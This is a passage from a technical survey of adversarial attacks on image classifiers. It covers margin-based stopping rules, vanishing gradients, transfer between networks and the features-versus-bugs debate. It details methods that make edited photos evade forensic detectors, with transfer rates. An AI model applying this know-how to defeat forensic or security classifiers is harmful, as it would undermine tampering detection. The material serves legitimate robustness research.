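The classifier is now wrong only in a strip between 0.6 and 0.9. An image moved 0.88 has more distortion than one moved 0.65, but it is less than half as far from the nearest boundary (0.02 compared with 0.05). An image moved 1.00 has the most distortion of the three, and the classifier labels it correctly again.

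Layers can multiply such folds. As x goes from 0 to 1, the function 2x − 2 · max(0, 2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, crossing 0.5 twice. If its output is fed into a second copy, the result crosses 0.5 four times, and with ten copies in a row it crosses 1,024 times. A classifier with about 20 ReLUs could change its label 1,024 times as a single pixel brightens from black to white.

Trained networks are probably nowhere near this extreme, but the effect occurs in them too. Liu and colleagues saw it when their attack succeeded in four separate ranges of distance along one line. Li and colleagues found that running an attack until the PSNR falls to a set limit is a poor way to control the attack's strength, and they suspect that some heavily distorted images crossed the target's boundary twice.

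### Vanishing gradients

Gradient-based attacks can also stall regardless of the boundary's shape, because many of them use softmax probabilities, which flatten out on both sides of the boundary.

With two classes, the probability of the wrong class depends only on the logit margin m:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Differentiating gives

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇m

At the boundary, the probability p is 0.5, so its gradient is 0.25 times the gradient of the margin. At a margin of 10, p is 0.999955 and the multiplier falls to about 0.000045, roughly 5,500 times smaller.

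Different losses keep different parts of the factor p(1 − p). A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a class's probability. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the wrong class it wants, which pulls the image towards that class. An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class, which pushes the image away from it. The logarithm cancels p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. The table gives the size of each gradient as a multiple of ∇m:

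| What the attack optimises | Margin −10 | Margin 0 | Margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.000045 | 0.25 | 0.000045 |
| Cross-entropy towards the wrong class | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.000045 |
| Cross-entropy away from the true class | 0.000045 | 0.5 | 0.99995 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A targeted attack with cross-entropy therefore starts well but stalls after it reaches the wrong class, which makes it hard to push the image far past the boundary. An untargeted attack with cross-entropy has trouble moving away from a confidently classified image but keeps its full gradient after crossing the boundary. The logit margin avoids both problems, provided that the attacker does not cap it at the boundary, as Carlini and Wagner's objective does by default.

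Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in otherwise identical attacks on handwritten digits, with random target classes. The three losses that used probabilities directly succeeded in 44%, 44% and 55% of cases. The two that took logarithms of probabilities and the two that used logits always succeeded, but cross-entropy needed changes about 25% larger than the best logit loss (4.35 against 3.47).

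The failures come partly from the constant c, which sets the weight of the loss against the distortion. Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient of a loss that they equate with the gradient of the output probability. It averaged about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. The attack therefore needs an enormous c to move away from the original image, but near the boundary the same c makes the distortion term negligible. For one of the probability losses, they needed an average c of a million.

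A small gradient matters less to attacks that use only its sign. The iterative gradient sign method takes the same step whether a pixel's gradient is 1 or 0.000045. It fails only when the gradient is exactly zero, which can happen because computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits and round extremely small values to zero.

The margin at which the gradient becomes zero depends on the code. A 32-bit number cannot represent values arbitrarily close to 1, so p rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. If the program then computes 1 − p, it gets zero, and so does the gradient. Softmax code usually stores the losing class's probability separately, and 32 bits can represent much smaller values near 0 than differences from 1. That probability and the gradient therefore stay nonzero until the margin reaches between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware handles the smallest numbers.

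Ordinary networks rarely produce margins of 100, but distilled networks can. Carlini and Wagner found that in most cases the losing probabilities on their distilled networks rounded to zero, and so did the gradients. This explains much of the defence's early reputation for stopping existing attacks, whose success rate it had cut from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attack succeeded every time. Dividing the logits by 100 again before softmax also made the older attack used by Szegedy and colleagues work. It did not fix the one-step gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

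Using logits does not help if the loss combines them badly. One version of JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, gives equal weight to every class's logit. It will not change a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same change raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the network would still not predict that class. Carlini and Wagner attribute the attack's failure on distilled networks to this equal weighting.

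Clipping can also make a gradient vanish. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but some attacks let the search leave this range and clip the image before passing it to the network. When a value is well above 1, small changes to it don't affect the clipped image, so the gradient for that pixel is zero even if a darker pixel would help the attack. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w.

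An attacker can fix vanishing gradients because they come from the loss and how the program computes it. An attacker can also partly correct for the scale of the logits, since dividing the margin by its gradient gives a fair estimate of depth where the network is close to linear. No loss removes the folds in the boundary, which are part of the network, or the worst-case hardness of finding the exact distance, which is inherent in the problem. In the folded two-pixel classifier, a logit loss would lead the attack to a distance of 0.75 and keep it there, but no loss could get it deeper than 0.15.

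## Requiring a confidence margin before the attack stops

An attacker cannot easily measure how far past the decision boundary an adversarial example lies, but can read the source model's logit margin after every step. Li and colleagues used this margin to control the strength of attacks on forensic detectors. They had found that stopping at a set PSNR worked poorly because of folds in the boundary and vanishing gradients, so they changed only the stopping rule, ending each attack when the margin reached a chosen value.

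### The new stopping rule

An attack normally stops once the wrong class has the higher logit, which means a logit margin above 0. Under the new rule it continues until

z(wrong class) − z(right class) > c

where z stands for the logits and c is a margin that the attacker sets in advance. An attack that never reaches c counts as a failure, even if the network already misclassifies the image.

The two-pixel classifier's boundary is 0.6 from the image, and requiring a margin of c = 0.25 makes the attack move the image 0.65. This is just enough to fool the second classifier too, whose boundary is 0.646 away in the same direction. On the folded version, the margin never exceeds 0.75, so an attack with c above 0.75 would fail.

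The rule works with any attack that proceeds in steps. Li and colleagues applied it to the iterative gradient sign method, a variant with momentum (which adds part of the earlier gradients to each new one), PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack already has a margin setting, κ, but standard software sometimes returns examples with margins below κ, so Li and colleagues enforced their own rule as well, with c equal to κ.

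The researchers tested three networks. BSnet and BC+net are the three-layer and nine-layer forensic architectures that Barni and colleagues had used, and VGGnet is a version of the photograph classifier VGG-16 with 13 convolutional layers. Each network learned to detect median filtering, resizing or faint added noise with at least 96.6% accuracy. The source and target networks differed in architecture, in training photographs (RAISE or VISION), or in both. In each test, the researchers attacked 500 edited patches to make them pass as untouched, and the attacks nearly always reached the required margin on the source.

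### One pair of detectors in detail

These results are for median filtering, with VGGnet as the source, BSnet as the target and RAISE photographs for both. The changes in grey levels are converted from the average PSNR.

| Required margin c | Carlini and Wagner: transfer rate | PSNR (typical change) | Iterative gradient sign: transfer rate | PSNR (typical change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 69.1 dB (0.09) | 27.2% | 58.1 dB (0.32) |
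| 12 | 50.6% | 54.6 dB (0.47) | 71.0% | 47.9 dB (1.03) |
| 12.5 | 70.1% | 51.5 dB (0.68) | 88.2% | 45.3 dB (1.39) |
| 13 | 91.2% | 48.1 dB (1.00) | 96.4% | 42.5 dB (1.91) |

Li and colleagues write in their introduction that the improvement comes with a "slightly larger distortion", though their abstract says only "larger". For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the PSNR falls by 21 dB between c = 0 and c = 13, which makes the change about 11 times longer. "Slightly" is a fair description of what a person would see, because a typical change of one grey level is still invisible, but it is misleading as a description of the geometry.

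The first row also shows that attacks can change the input by different amounts even when none has a required margin (c = 0). The gradient sign method usually crossed the boundary in one or two steps, but these were so coarse that its changes were about three and a half times as long as Carlini and Wagner's. Its examples transferred 27.2% of the time at c = 0. Momentum, which is supposed to help transfer, made no difference at c = 0 and almost none at higher margins.

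The table gives a rough estimate of the distance to the target's boundary. About half of Carlini and Wagner's examples transfer at c = 12, where the change is 5.3 times as long as at c = 0. If the attack keeps roughly the same direction as c rises, BSnet's boundary is typically about five times as far from the image as VGGnet's along that path. The corresponding ratio was only about 1.2 in Tramèr and colleagues' digit experiments. Part of the difference probably comes from the attacks, because Carlini and Wagner's search finds closer points on the source's boundary than following a single gradient direction does.

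Three attacks in this test changed the images by about one grey level but transferred at very different rates. Carlini and Wagner's attack with c = 13 transferred 91.2% of the time, and the gradient sign method with c = 12 transferred 71.0% of the time. One step of DI²-FGSM, a gradient sign attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, transferred 51.8% of the time. The length of a change is therefore not enough to predict transfer. The margin is not enough either, because at the same margin of c = 12 the gradient sign method made a change twice as long as Carlini and Wagner's attack and transferred more often.

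### The cost on other pairs

The pattern held for most of the other pairs, but the increase in distortion varied a great deal. The next table covers Carlini and Wagner's attack, and its last column shows how many times larger the average distortion became. Where the table lists only one set of photographs, both networks trained on it.

| Task | Source and target | c = 0 | Largest c | Change longer by |
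|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | BSnet to BC+net (RAISE) | 0.2%, 72.0 dB | c = 100: 83.6%, 45.2 dB | 22 times |
| Median filter | BSnet (VISION) to BC+net (RAISE) | 0.0%, 70.5 dB | c = 100: 78.0%, 45.1 dB | 19 times |
| Added noise | BSnet (RAISE) to BSnet (VISION) | 0.2%, 65.0 dB | c = 40: 95.4%, 45.5 dB | 9 times |
| Resizing | VGGnet to BSnet (RAISE) | 1.2%, 71.5 dB | c = 19: 64.4%, 32.2 dB | 92 times |
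| Resizing | BSnet to BC+net (RAISE) | 0.4%, 68.3 dB | c = 100: 80.4%, 34.0 dB | 52 times |
| Resizing | BSnet (VISION) to BC+net (RAISE) | 0.8%, 73.3 dB | c = 400: 17.0%, 33.6 dB | 97 times |

For resizing, the typical change at the largest margins is five or six grey levels, so calling it "slightly larger" is hard to defend, even for a human viewer.

Values of c are not comparable between networks. For median filtering, a margin of 13 on VGGnet and 100 on BSnet gave similar transfer rates because the two networks' logits have different scales. Even on one network, equal increases in c can require very different amounts of added distortion. On the median-filtering VGGnet, raising c from 0 to 12 increased the typical distortion by about 0.4 grey levels, and raising it from 12 to 13 added another 0.5. An attacker therefore has to find a useful c separately for each source network.

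The target that is easier to fool at c = 0 may be harder to fool at a larger margin. Li and colleagues tested examples made against the BSnet resizing detector on two other detectors. A BSnet trained on VISION photographs misclassified 9.8% of the examples at c = 0 and 39.2% at c = 50. A BC+net trained on the same photographs as the source misclassified 0.4% at c = 0 and 82.4% at c = 50. The VISION detector's boundary may be very close to a few images and far from most of the others, while BC+net's may be at a moderate distance from nearly all of them. A test at c = 0 alone would have wrongly suggested that the VISION detector was the more vulnerable of the two to an attacker willing to change the images more.

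DI²-FGSM transferred better than the attacks that required a margin in some tests and much worse in others. On the noise detectors, 30 steps of DI²-FGSM transferred only 21.4% of the time at a PSNR of 37.4 dB, compared with 95.4% at 45.5 dB for Carlini and Wagner's attack with c = 40. On the BSnet resizing detectors trained on different photographs, three steps transferred 80.0% of the time at 41.2 dB, compared with 67.2% at 41.7 dB for the gradient sign method with c = 50. Li and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, since an attacker could both apply random transformations and require a margin.

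### Where a larger margin did not help

Raising c eventually lowered the transfer rate in one resizing test. With BSnet as the source and BC+net as the target, examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred 82.4% of the time at c = 50, 85.2% at c = 80 and 80.4% at c = 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some images moved so far that they crossed the target's boundary a second time, back into the correct region. Their example is an image that the source still misclassifies at c = 100 but the target classifies correctly.

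That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The drop from 85.2% to 80.4% is only 24 images out of 500. Over the same range, PGD's rate fell by 1.2 points and the gradient sign method's rose by 1.4. The attack may also take a different path when it aims for a larger margin, so an image could end up outside the region where the target is wrong without ever having passed through it.

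Transfer failed more clearly in the reverse direction. When resizing examples made on BC+net were tested on BSnet, the transfer rate rose from 0–2% to only about 20% within the allowed distortion. The researchers attribute this to nearly vanished gradients. But Carlini and Wagner's loss uses logits, so softmax should not make it stall, and the attacks still reached the required margins on BC+net nearly every time. Perhaps the changes that raise BC+net's margin barely move an image towards BSnet's boundary.

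### An earlier test against defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner had raised κ for a similar purpose in 2016. They wanted to show that defensive distillation, a defence that inflates a network's logits, could not stop attacks computed on an ordinary network.

They trained two ordinary networks on handwritten digits, each on half of the training data, and attacked one of them, increasing κ from 0 to 40. The rate at which the examples transferred to the second network rose roughly linearly until κ reached 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they replaced the second network with a distilled one, the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

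The distilled network's enormous logits and vanishing gradients did not protect it here, because the attack used only the source model's logits and gradients. The attacker did have to go further to fool the distilled network, probably because its decision boundary was somewhat farther away, as the direct attacks had also suggested.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that a convincing defence must stop both direct attacks and high-confidence examples made on an undefended model. Near-boundary examples would have made distillation look much better, since they often fail to transfer even between two undefended networks.

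### Requiring the margin on a different network

A margin on the source model is only indirect evidence about the target model. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2021) moved the stopping rule to a separate network. They wanted to find the smallest change to each photograph that would still fool a target the attacker cannot see.

The attacker divides the available networks into a training group, used to compute the change, and a validation group, used only to decide when to stop. The budget rises from 4 grey levels to 8, 12, 16 and 20, and each round starts from the previous result. The attack stops when, at the end of a round, the probability that the validation group gives to the right class is below a threshold. Requiring a low probability, rather than just a wrong label, has much the same effect as requiring a margin. If the two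 groups were the same, the attack would stop too early, since an image can fool the networks it was made for long before it fools any others.

In their main test, each group had three networks and the target was Inception-ResNet-v2. They compared the method with a strong fixed-budget attack that combines momentum, random resizing and a blurred gradient. Choosing the size separately for each photograph raised the transfer rate from 63.9% to 69.4% and reduced the average size of the successful changes from about 8.7 grey levels to 7.4. These averages are harmonic means because their score averages the reciprocal of the size. Their longer version, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), uses a different underlying attack and reports a rise from 68.1% to 82.5% with slightly smaller changes.

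The smallest change that transfers is far larger than the smallest change that fools one network. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 directly by changing each pixel value by at most about one grey level. The comparison is rough, because the targets differ and the smallest budget Liu, Zhang and Zhang used was 4 grey levels, so their method could not have found anything smaller.

The transfer rates in the main test are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that scored best on the target itself, and the best threshold depended on how they divided the networks. Their overall score still improved across three different divisions. They also beat 1,558 other teams in a competition where contestants had no access to the defending models, but their entry used eight networks in each group, so the win does not show how much the stopping rule contributed.

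### Margins as the goal of a fixed-budget attack

Most later work gives the attack a fixed budget and changes the loss instead of the stopping rule, mainly because targeted attacks with cross-entropy stall after they reach the target class. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tracked 50 adversarial images made on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the margin rose quickly and then stalled, as did targeted transfer to VGG-16. A loss that simply raises the target class's logit kept the margin growing and gave much better transfer. Dividing the logits by 5 or 20 before softmax also kept the margin growing under cross-entropy.

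Work from 2025 and 2026 gives this idea mixed support. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) reports that, on aerial and satellite images, attacks using cross-entropy alone transferred worse than attacks using a logit loss. Adding a term that smooths the perturbation improved transfer further, particularly to a target model with a different architecture.

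The largest comparison is less favourable to the margin method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran targeted attacks from a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 grey levels and 300 steps. On average across the 12 other models and defences, Weng and colleagues' margin method succeeded 11.0% of the time and the simple logit loss 11.2%. An attack that randomly mixes the network's internal values for the adversarial image with those for ordinary images reached 32.4%.

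Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on a network's internal values consistently transfer better than attacks on its logits. Their results support this only for the mixing attack, because the other two attacks on internal values had average transfer rates of 4.3% and 6.3%, below both logit methods. The logit methods also reached the intended class on the source model only about 57% of the time, compared with 99% for mixing, so this is a weak test of what a large margin can do.

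A margin loss can also help an attack find an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with three classes whose logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1) the logits are 1, 0 and 0, so the model correctly predicts the first class. The attacker may move the point by up to 0.8. Raising the cross-entropy moves it to (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the prediction is still correct. Raising the margin moves it diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), where the third class has the largest logit by 0.13. Cross-entropy fails here because the move that most reduces the correct class's probability leaves both wrong logits unchanged, while an error requires only one of them to exceed the correct logit.

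The same effect appears in a query attack that makes random changes and uses the model's scores. In *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), this attack fooled a ResNet-50 98.7% of the time with a margin loss and 85.0% with cross-entropy. Committing to one wrong class early in the attack raised the cross-entropy rate to 98.0%. These rates are for the attacked model itself, so they aren't direct evidence about transfer.

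*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) derives a guarantee that links margin to transfer. It imagines an ideal classifier and supposes that real models disagree with it by at most D on average. If the ideal classifier gives the attacker's class a margin of γ, then any model whose disagreement is less than γ²/2 will choose that class too. By Markov's inequality, the share of models with a larger disagreement is at most D divided by γ²/2, so

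transfer rate ≥ 1 − 2D/γ²

With D = 0.02, a margin of 0.2 gives no guarantee of transfer, while a margin of 0.4 guarantees a transfer rate of at least 75%. But γ is the margin on the ideal classifier, and an attacker can raise only the margin on the source model. If the attack exploits a peculiarity of the source model, the source margin can grow while γ stays the same.

Two recent studies suggest that this happens. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), PGD quickly raised the source's loss, but the loss on the target, Inception v3, soon levelled off. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) made examples on a malware-detecting neural network and tested them on a random forest. The ratio of an attack's success rate on the target to its success rate on the source was on average 19.4% higher for the one-step gradient sign method than for PGD. The study concludes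 that PGD overfits to the source's boundary. But the ratio exaggerates the difference, because it falls when an attack fools the source more often, even if it fools the target just as often.

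## Whether distance or direction explains failed transfer

A larger margin on the source model usually helps an adversarial example transfer, but sometimes the margin grows and the target model's output hardly changes. Distance past the source's boundary therefore can't explain every failure. Researchers have also attributed failures to which patterns in the image the attack alters and to the shape of the source's loss around the finished example.

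If distance is the problem, the attack changes the image in a direction that would fool both networks, but the change is too small to fool the second. The best evidence for this is that transfer rose sharply when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their changes to handwritten digits without altering their directions.

According to the feature explanation, a network learns some patterns from the data and picks up others by accident during training. A change that alters a pattern in the data should fool every network that relies on that pattern, but one that exploits a pattern a single network picked up by accident fools only that network. Enlarging the change may not help, because the target network may have no decision boundary nearby in that direction. This would explain why some attacks fail to transfer even when large changes are allowed.

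In the sharpness explanation, an attack is like a search for low ground, where height represents how far the source model is from making the error. Some examples end up in a broad valley and others in a narrow hole. A second model has a similar landscape, slightly shifted. The shift can leave an example outside a narrow hole, but it hardly affects one in a broad valley. Consistent with this, attacks that search for broad valleys tend to transfer better.

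Katzir and Elovici argue that the transfer of a single example depends only on where the target's boundaries lie relative to the original and altered images. This is true whether distance or direction explains failed transfer. The two explanations differ on why the target's boundary so often fails to lie between the two images, and on whether a longer change would reach it.

### Patterns that people do not see

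Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the feature explanation its standard form. For them a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

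It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push its average below zero. Suppose two features have averages of 0.9 and 0.5, and a permitted change can lower the first by 0.2 and the second by 1.0. After an attack, the first feature's average is 0.7, so it still points to the right class, while the second's is −0.5, so it points to the wrong one.

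Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use both robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that two networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data will probably learn similar non-robust features. A change that reverses one of these features then makes both networks misclassify the input.

To show that such features exist, they altered training photographs slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to a different class, and then relabelled the photographs with that class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels:

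| Training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because everything a person can see in those pictures points to the wrong class. A network that had learned from the visible content would have mislabelled the test photographs, so the trained network must have learned something useful from the small changes.

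The random version is weaker evidence because Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features in the altered pictures could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they designed the fixed-class version partly to rule out this explanation, since its robust features would lead a model to the wrong answer.

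Ilyas and colleagues then tested the link with transfer by training five architectures on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. Five architectures are a small sample for identifying a trend, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for other reasons.

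Tramèr and colleagues had shown earlier that an attacker can use the data alone, without any network, to find a direction that fools several kinds of model. They took handwritten 3s and 7s and shifted each image towards the other class, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. A shift of length 4 cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, of a quadratic model from 99.3% to 51%, and of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. A CNN's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. These shifts are large, and some leave a faint trace of the other digit in the image.

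### Examples built to fail on other networks

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also avoid the shared features. He trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the source and ten more from different random starts as an ensemble. For an image x with the right class y and a chosen wrong class t, his attack minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

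where f is the source, the fᵢ are the ten other networks and L is the cross-entropy. The first term pulls the source towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the ensemble on the right one. He then tried the results on a newly trained ResNet18 that had played no part in the attack, and counted a transfer only if it gave the chosen wrong class.

| Budget | Attack | Success on the source | Transfer rate |
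|---|---|---|---|
| 8 grey levels per pixel value | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| 8 grey levels per pixel value | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2 distortion of 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2 distortion of 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on PGD's altered pictures, with changes limited to 8 grey levels, classified 23.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. A network trained on his own examples classified 2.5% correctly, because it had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong class. His attack had fooled the source network without adding anything that another network could learn from.

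Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, and gives an artificial case in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. But when he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 images until it had also memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. A network he trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

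Engstrom and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist and say they never meant to rule out bugs. They point out that Nakkiran's examples fit their trend, since the examples don't transfer and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

Nakkiran's comparison suggests that direction explains the failed transfer, since both attacks had the same budget, but it does not rule out distance. Nakkiran does not report how far past the source model's boundary the examples lie, and the second term in his objective works against the first wherever the networks agree. His examples may therefore lie closer to the boundary than PGD's, even if the perturbations are equally large.

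### Scoring each example on an ensemble

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* turns Nakkiran's idea into a measurement. For each attacked ResNet50, the researchers trained four more in the same way from different random starts and averaged their output probabilities. They measured how much an attack changes this average with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. To get the score, they divided this distance by the typical distance between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack changes the average about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means it hardly changes the average.

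The adversarial examples were made from CIFAR-10 images with 100 steps of targeted PGD, and only those that fooled the attacked network were kept. The table gives the share of these with a score below 0.05 for each of three training methods.

| Budget, in grey levels | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – |
| 3 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – |
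| 5 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| 16 | – | – | 18.1% |
| 32 | – | – | 2.3% |

With ordinary training, the share of successful examples that barely affect the other networks drops from about half at a budget of 1 grey level to almost zero at 8. For house-number photographs, it drops from 22.3% at 3 grey levels to 0.6% at 8. The researchers conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a non-robust feature, and that PGD starts altering these features once the budget is large enough.

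If the ensemble is almost certain of the right class and the attack shifts a small probability q to a wrong one, the score is roughly √(q/2), so a score of 0.05 corresponds to a shift of half a percentage point. If we treat the ensemble as a single two-class network in which the right class led by 10 logits before the attack, it still leads by about 5.3 afterward. Low-scoring examples therefore stop well short of the ensemble's boundary, having covered at most about half the distance to it. But doubling the change might still fool the ensemble, so a low score does not prove that the direction is useless.

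An ensemble just about to change its answer would score about 0.56. Many examples that score above 0.05 therefore don't fool the ensemble either, so the 0.1% figure at 8 grey levels does not mean that the other 99.9% transferred.

Distance could also explain the fall from 51.4% to 0.1%. An attack limited to 1 grey level fooled the ordinary network on only about a third of the images, presumably those nearest the boundary, and it can't have gone far past the boundary on most of them. With 8 grey levels, the same attack can go much further. The score measures how other networks respond, which is nearly the same as measuring transfer, so we can't use it to explain why an example failed to transfer.

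The study also measured the smallest change that would fool a network when the attack followed the ensemble's gradients, which should favour shared features. This change averaged 3.3 grey levels, whereas a direct attack limited to 3 grey levels fooled the same type of network on about 96% of images. The nearest part of a network's boundary therefore tends to lie in a direction that the other networks' gradients would not point to, as the selection effect predicts.

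### Small rotations and sharp minima

The same researchers tested whether adversarial examples kept the attacker's class after the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training. With a budget of 16 grey levels, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples did, compared with 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, 85.7% went back to the right class.

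The fragility of Nakkiran's examples under small rotations doesn't show that they lie very close to the boundary, because a small rotation can change many pixels by far more than 16 grey levels. The network has learned to ignore rotations of the patterns it found in the data, but nothing in training would teach it to ignore rotations of a quirk. The fragility therefore fits the feature explanation well, though an example close to the boundary would probably be fragile too.

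The researchers also plotted the loss around individual examples. Low-scoring examples lay in sharp minima, while the loss around high-scoring ones was about as smooth as it was around ordinary images. So they tried sharpness-aware training, which chooses weights whose loss stays low even when all the weights shift a little. As the table shows, this cut the share of low-scoring examples at 1 grey level from 51.4% to 9.2%. But the smallest change along the ensemble's gradients that fooled the network stayed at 3.3 grey levels, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network. They conclude that sharpness-aware training removes bugs without making the learned features more robust.

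Another explanation is possible, because the four comparison networks shared a training method with the attacked one. If sharpness-aware training makes separate runs more alike, their boundaries will lie closer together and fewer examples will fall between them. The share of low-scoring examples would then drop even if each network had as many sharp spots as before.

Bugs do not explain every weakness. Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images gave some robustness, but in the 2026 replication accuracy under an attack of 8 grey levels was only 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which questions whether non-robust features are useful, took this kind of shortfall as a sign that robust features are not enough for a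 robust network. In the replication, however, only 6.4% of the successful examples at 8 grey levels scored below 0.05, so most also affected the ensemble. The 2026 researchers infer that the network had relearned non-robust features from the rebuilt images.

### Two accurate models with separate weaknesses

The clearest case of transfer failing because of direction comes from data that Tramèr and colleagues designed to produce it. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of adversarial examples with perturbations of length 4 transferred between them. They then added a mark to two pixels in the centre of every image, allowing pixel values to be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

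The product of the two pixels is now negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. This kind of rule, in which only the combination of the two signs matters, is called XOR. A quadratic model can multiply pixels, so it learns the rule. A linear model can only add weighted pixels, and neither pixel predicts the class by itself, so the model uses the shape of the digit instead of the mark.

Small changes still fool both models, but each model requires a different one. The standard gradient attack fools the linear model but doesn't change the product. Reversing the sign of one centre pixel turns a product of −1 into +1, which fools the quadratic model but doesn't affect the linear one. To fool both, an attacker has to combine the two changes. Each attack moves parallel to the other model's boundary, so no overshoot would be large enough to meet the transfer condition.

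Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset works like this. The resizing detectors of Barni and colleagues may come close, since examples made against one almost never fooled the other, even with a large overshoot. Transfer can also fail one way but not the other. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) shows that adversarial directions for ReLU networks transfer to linear classifiers, while the reverse need not hold.

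### Attacks that change fewer pixels

If direction matters, two attacks that reach the same margin in different directions should transfer differently. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, come close to testing this. They added an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute changes, to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

c · g(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

With β = 0, this is Carlini and Wagner's attack. With a positive β, each step restores any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and moves every other pixel back by β. The attack therefore concentrates its changes in fewer pixels.

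In one experiment, adversarial examples made on an ordinary network for handwritten digits were tested on a defensively distilled one. At a required margin of κ = 0, no attack transferred well. As κ rose, the L1 attack reached a transfer rate of nearly 99% at κ = 50, while Carlini and Wagner's attack peaked at nearly 88% at κ = 40. Very large values of κ lowered both rates, perhaps because the search for adversarial examples began to fail.

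At κ = 0 the two attacks had almost the same average L2 distortion, 2.00 and 1.97, so they evidently differed more in direction than in length. But Chen, Sharma and colleagues did not hold L2 distortion equal at the larger margins, where the transfer rates diverge, so the L1 attack may have transferred better simply because it moved the inputs further. Carlini and Wagner also reported a 100% transfer rate for their own attack at κ = 40 in a similar test, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the setup.

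Sparse changes do not generally transfer better either. JSMA changes only a few pixels, but on most of the forensic detectors it transferred no better than the fine gradient attack. How an attack chooses its pixels probably matters more than how many it changes.

### The dispute over flatness

The sharpness explanation has led to many attacks, but its theory is less developed. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) both report that examples in flatter regions of the loss transfer better, but acknowledge that they cannot explain why.

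*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) supplies a bound. In simplified form,

error on the target ≤ worst error on the sources within ρ + D/c₁ + other terms

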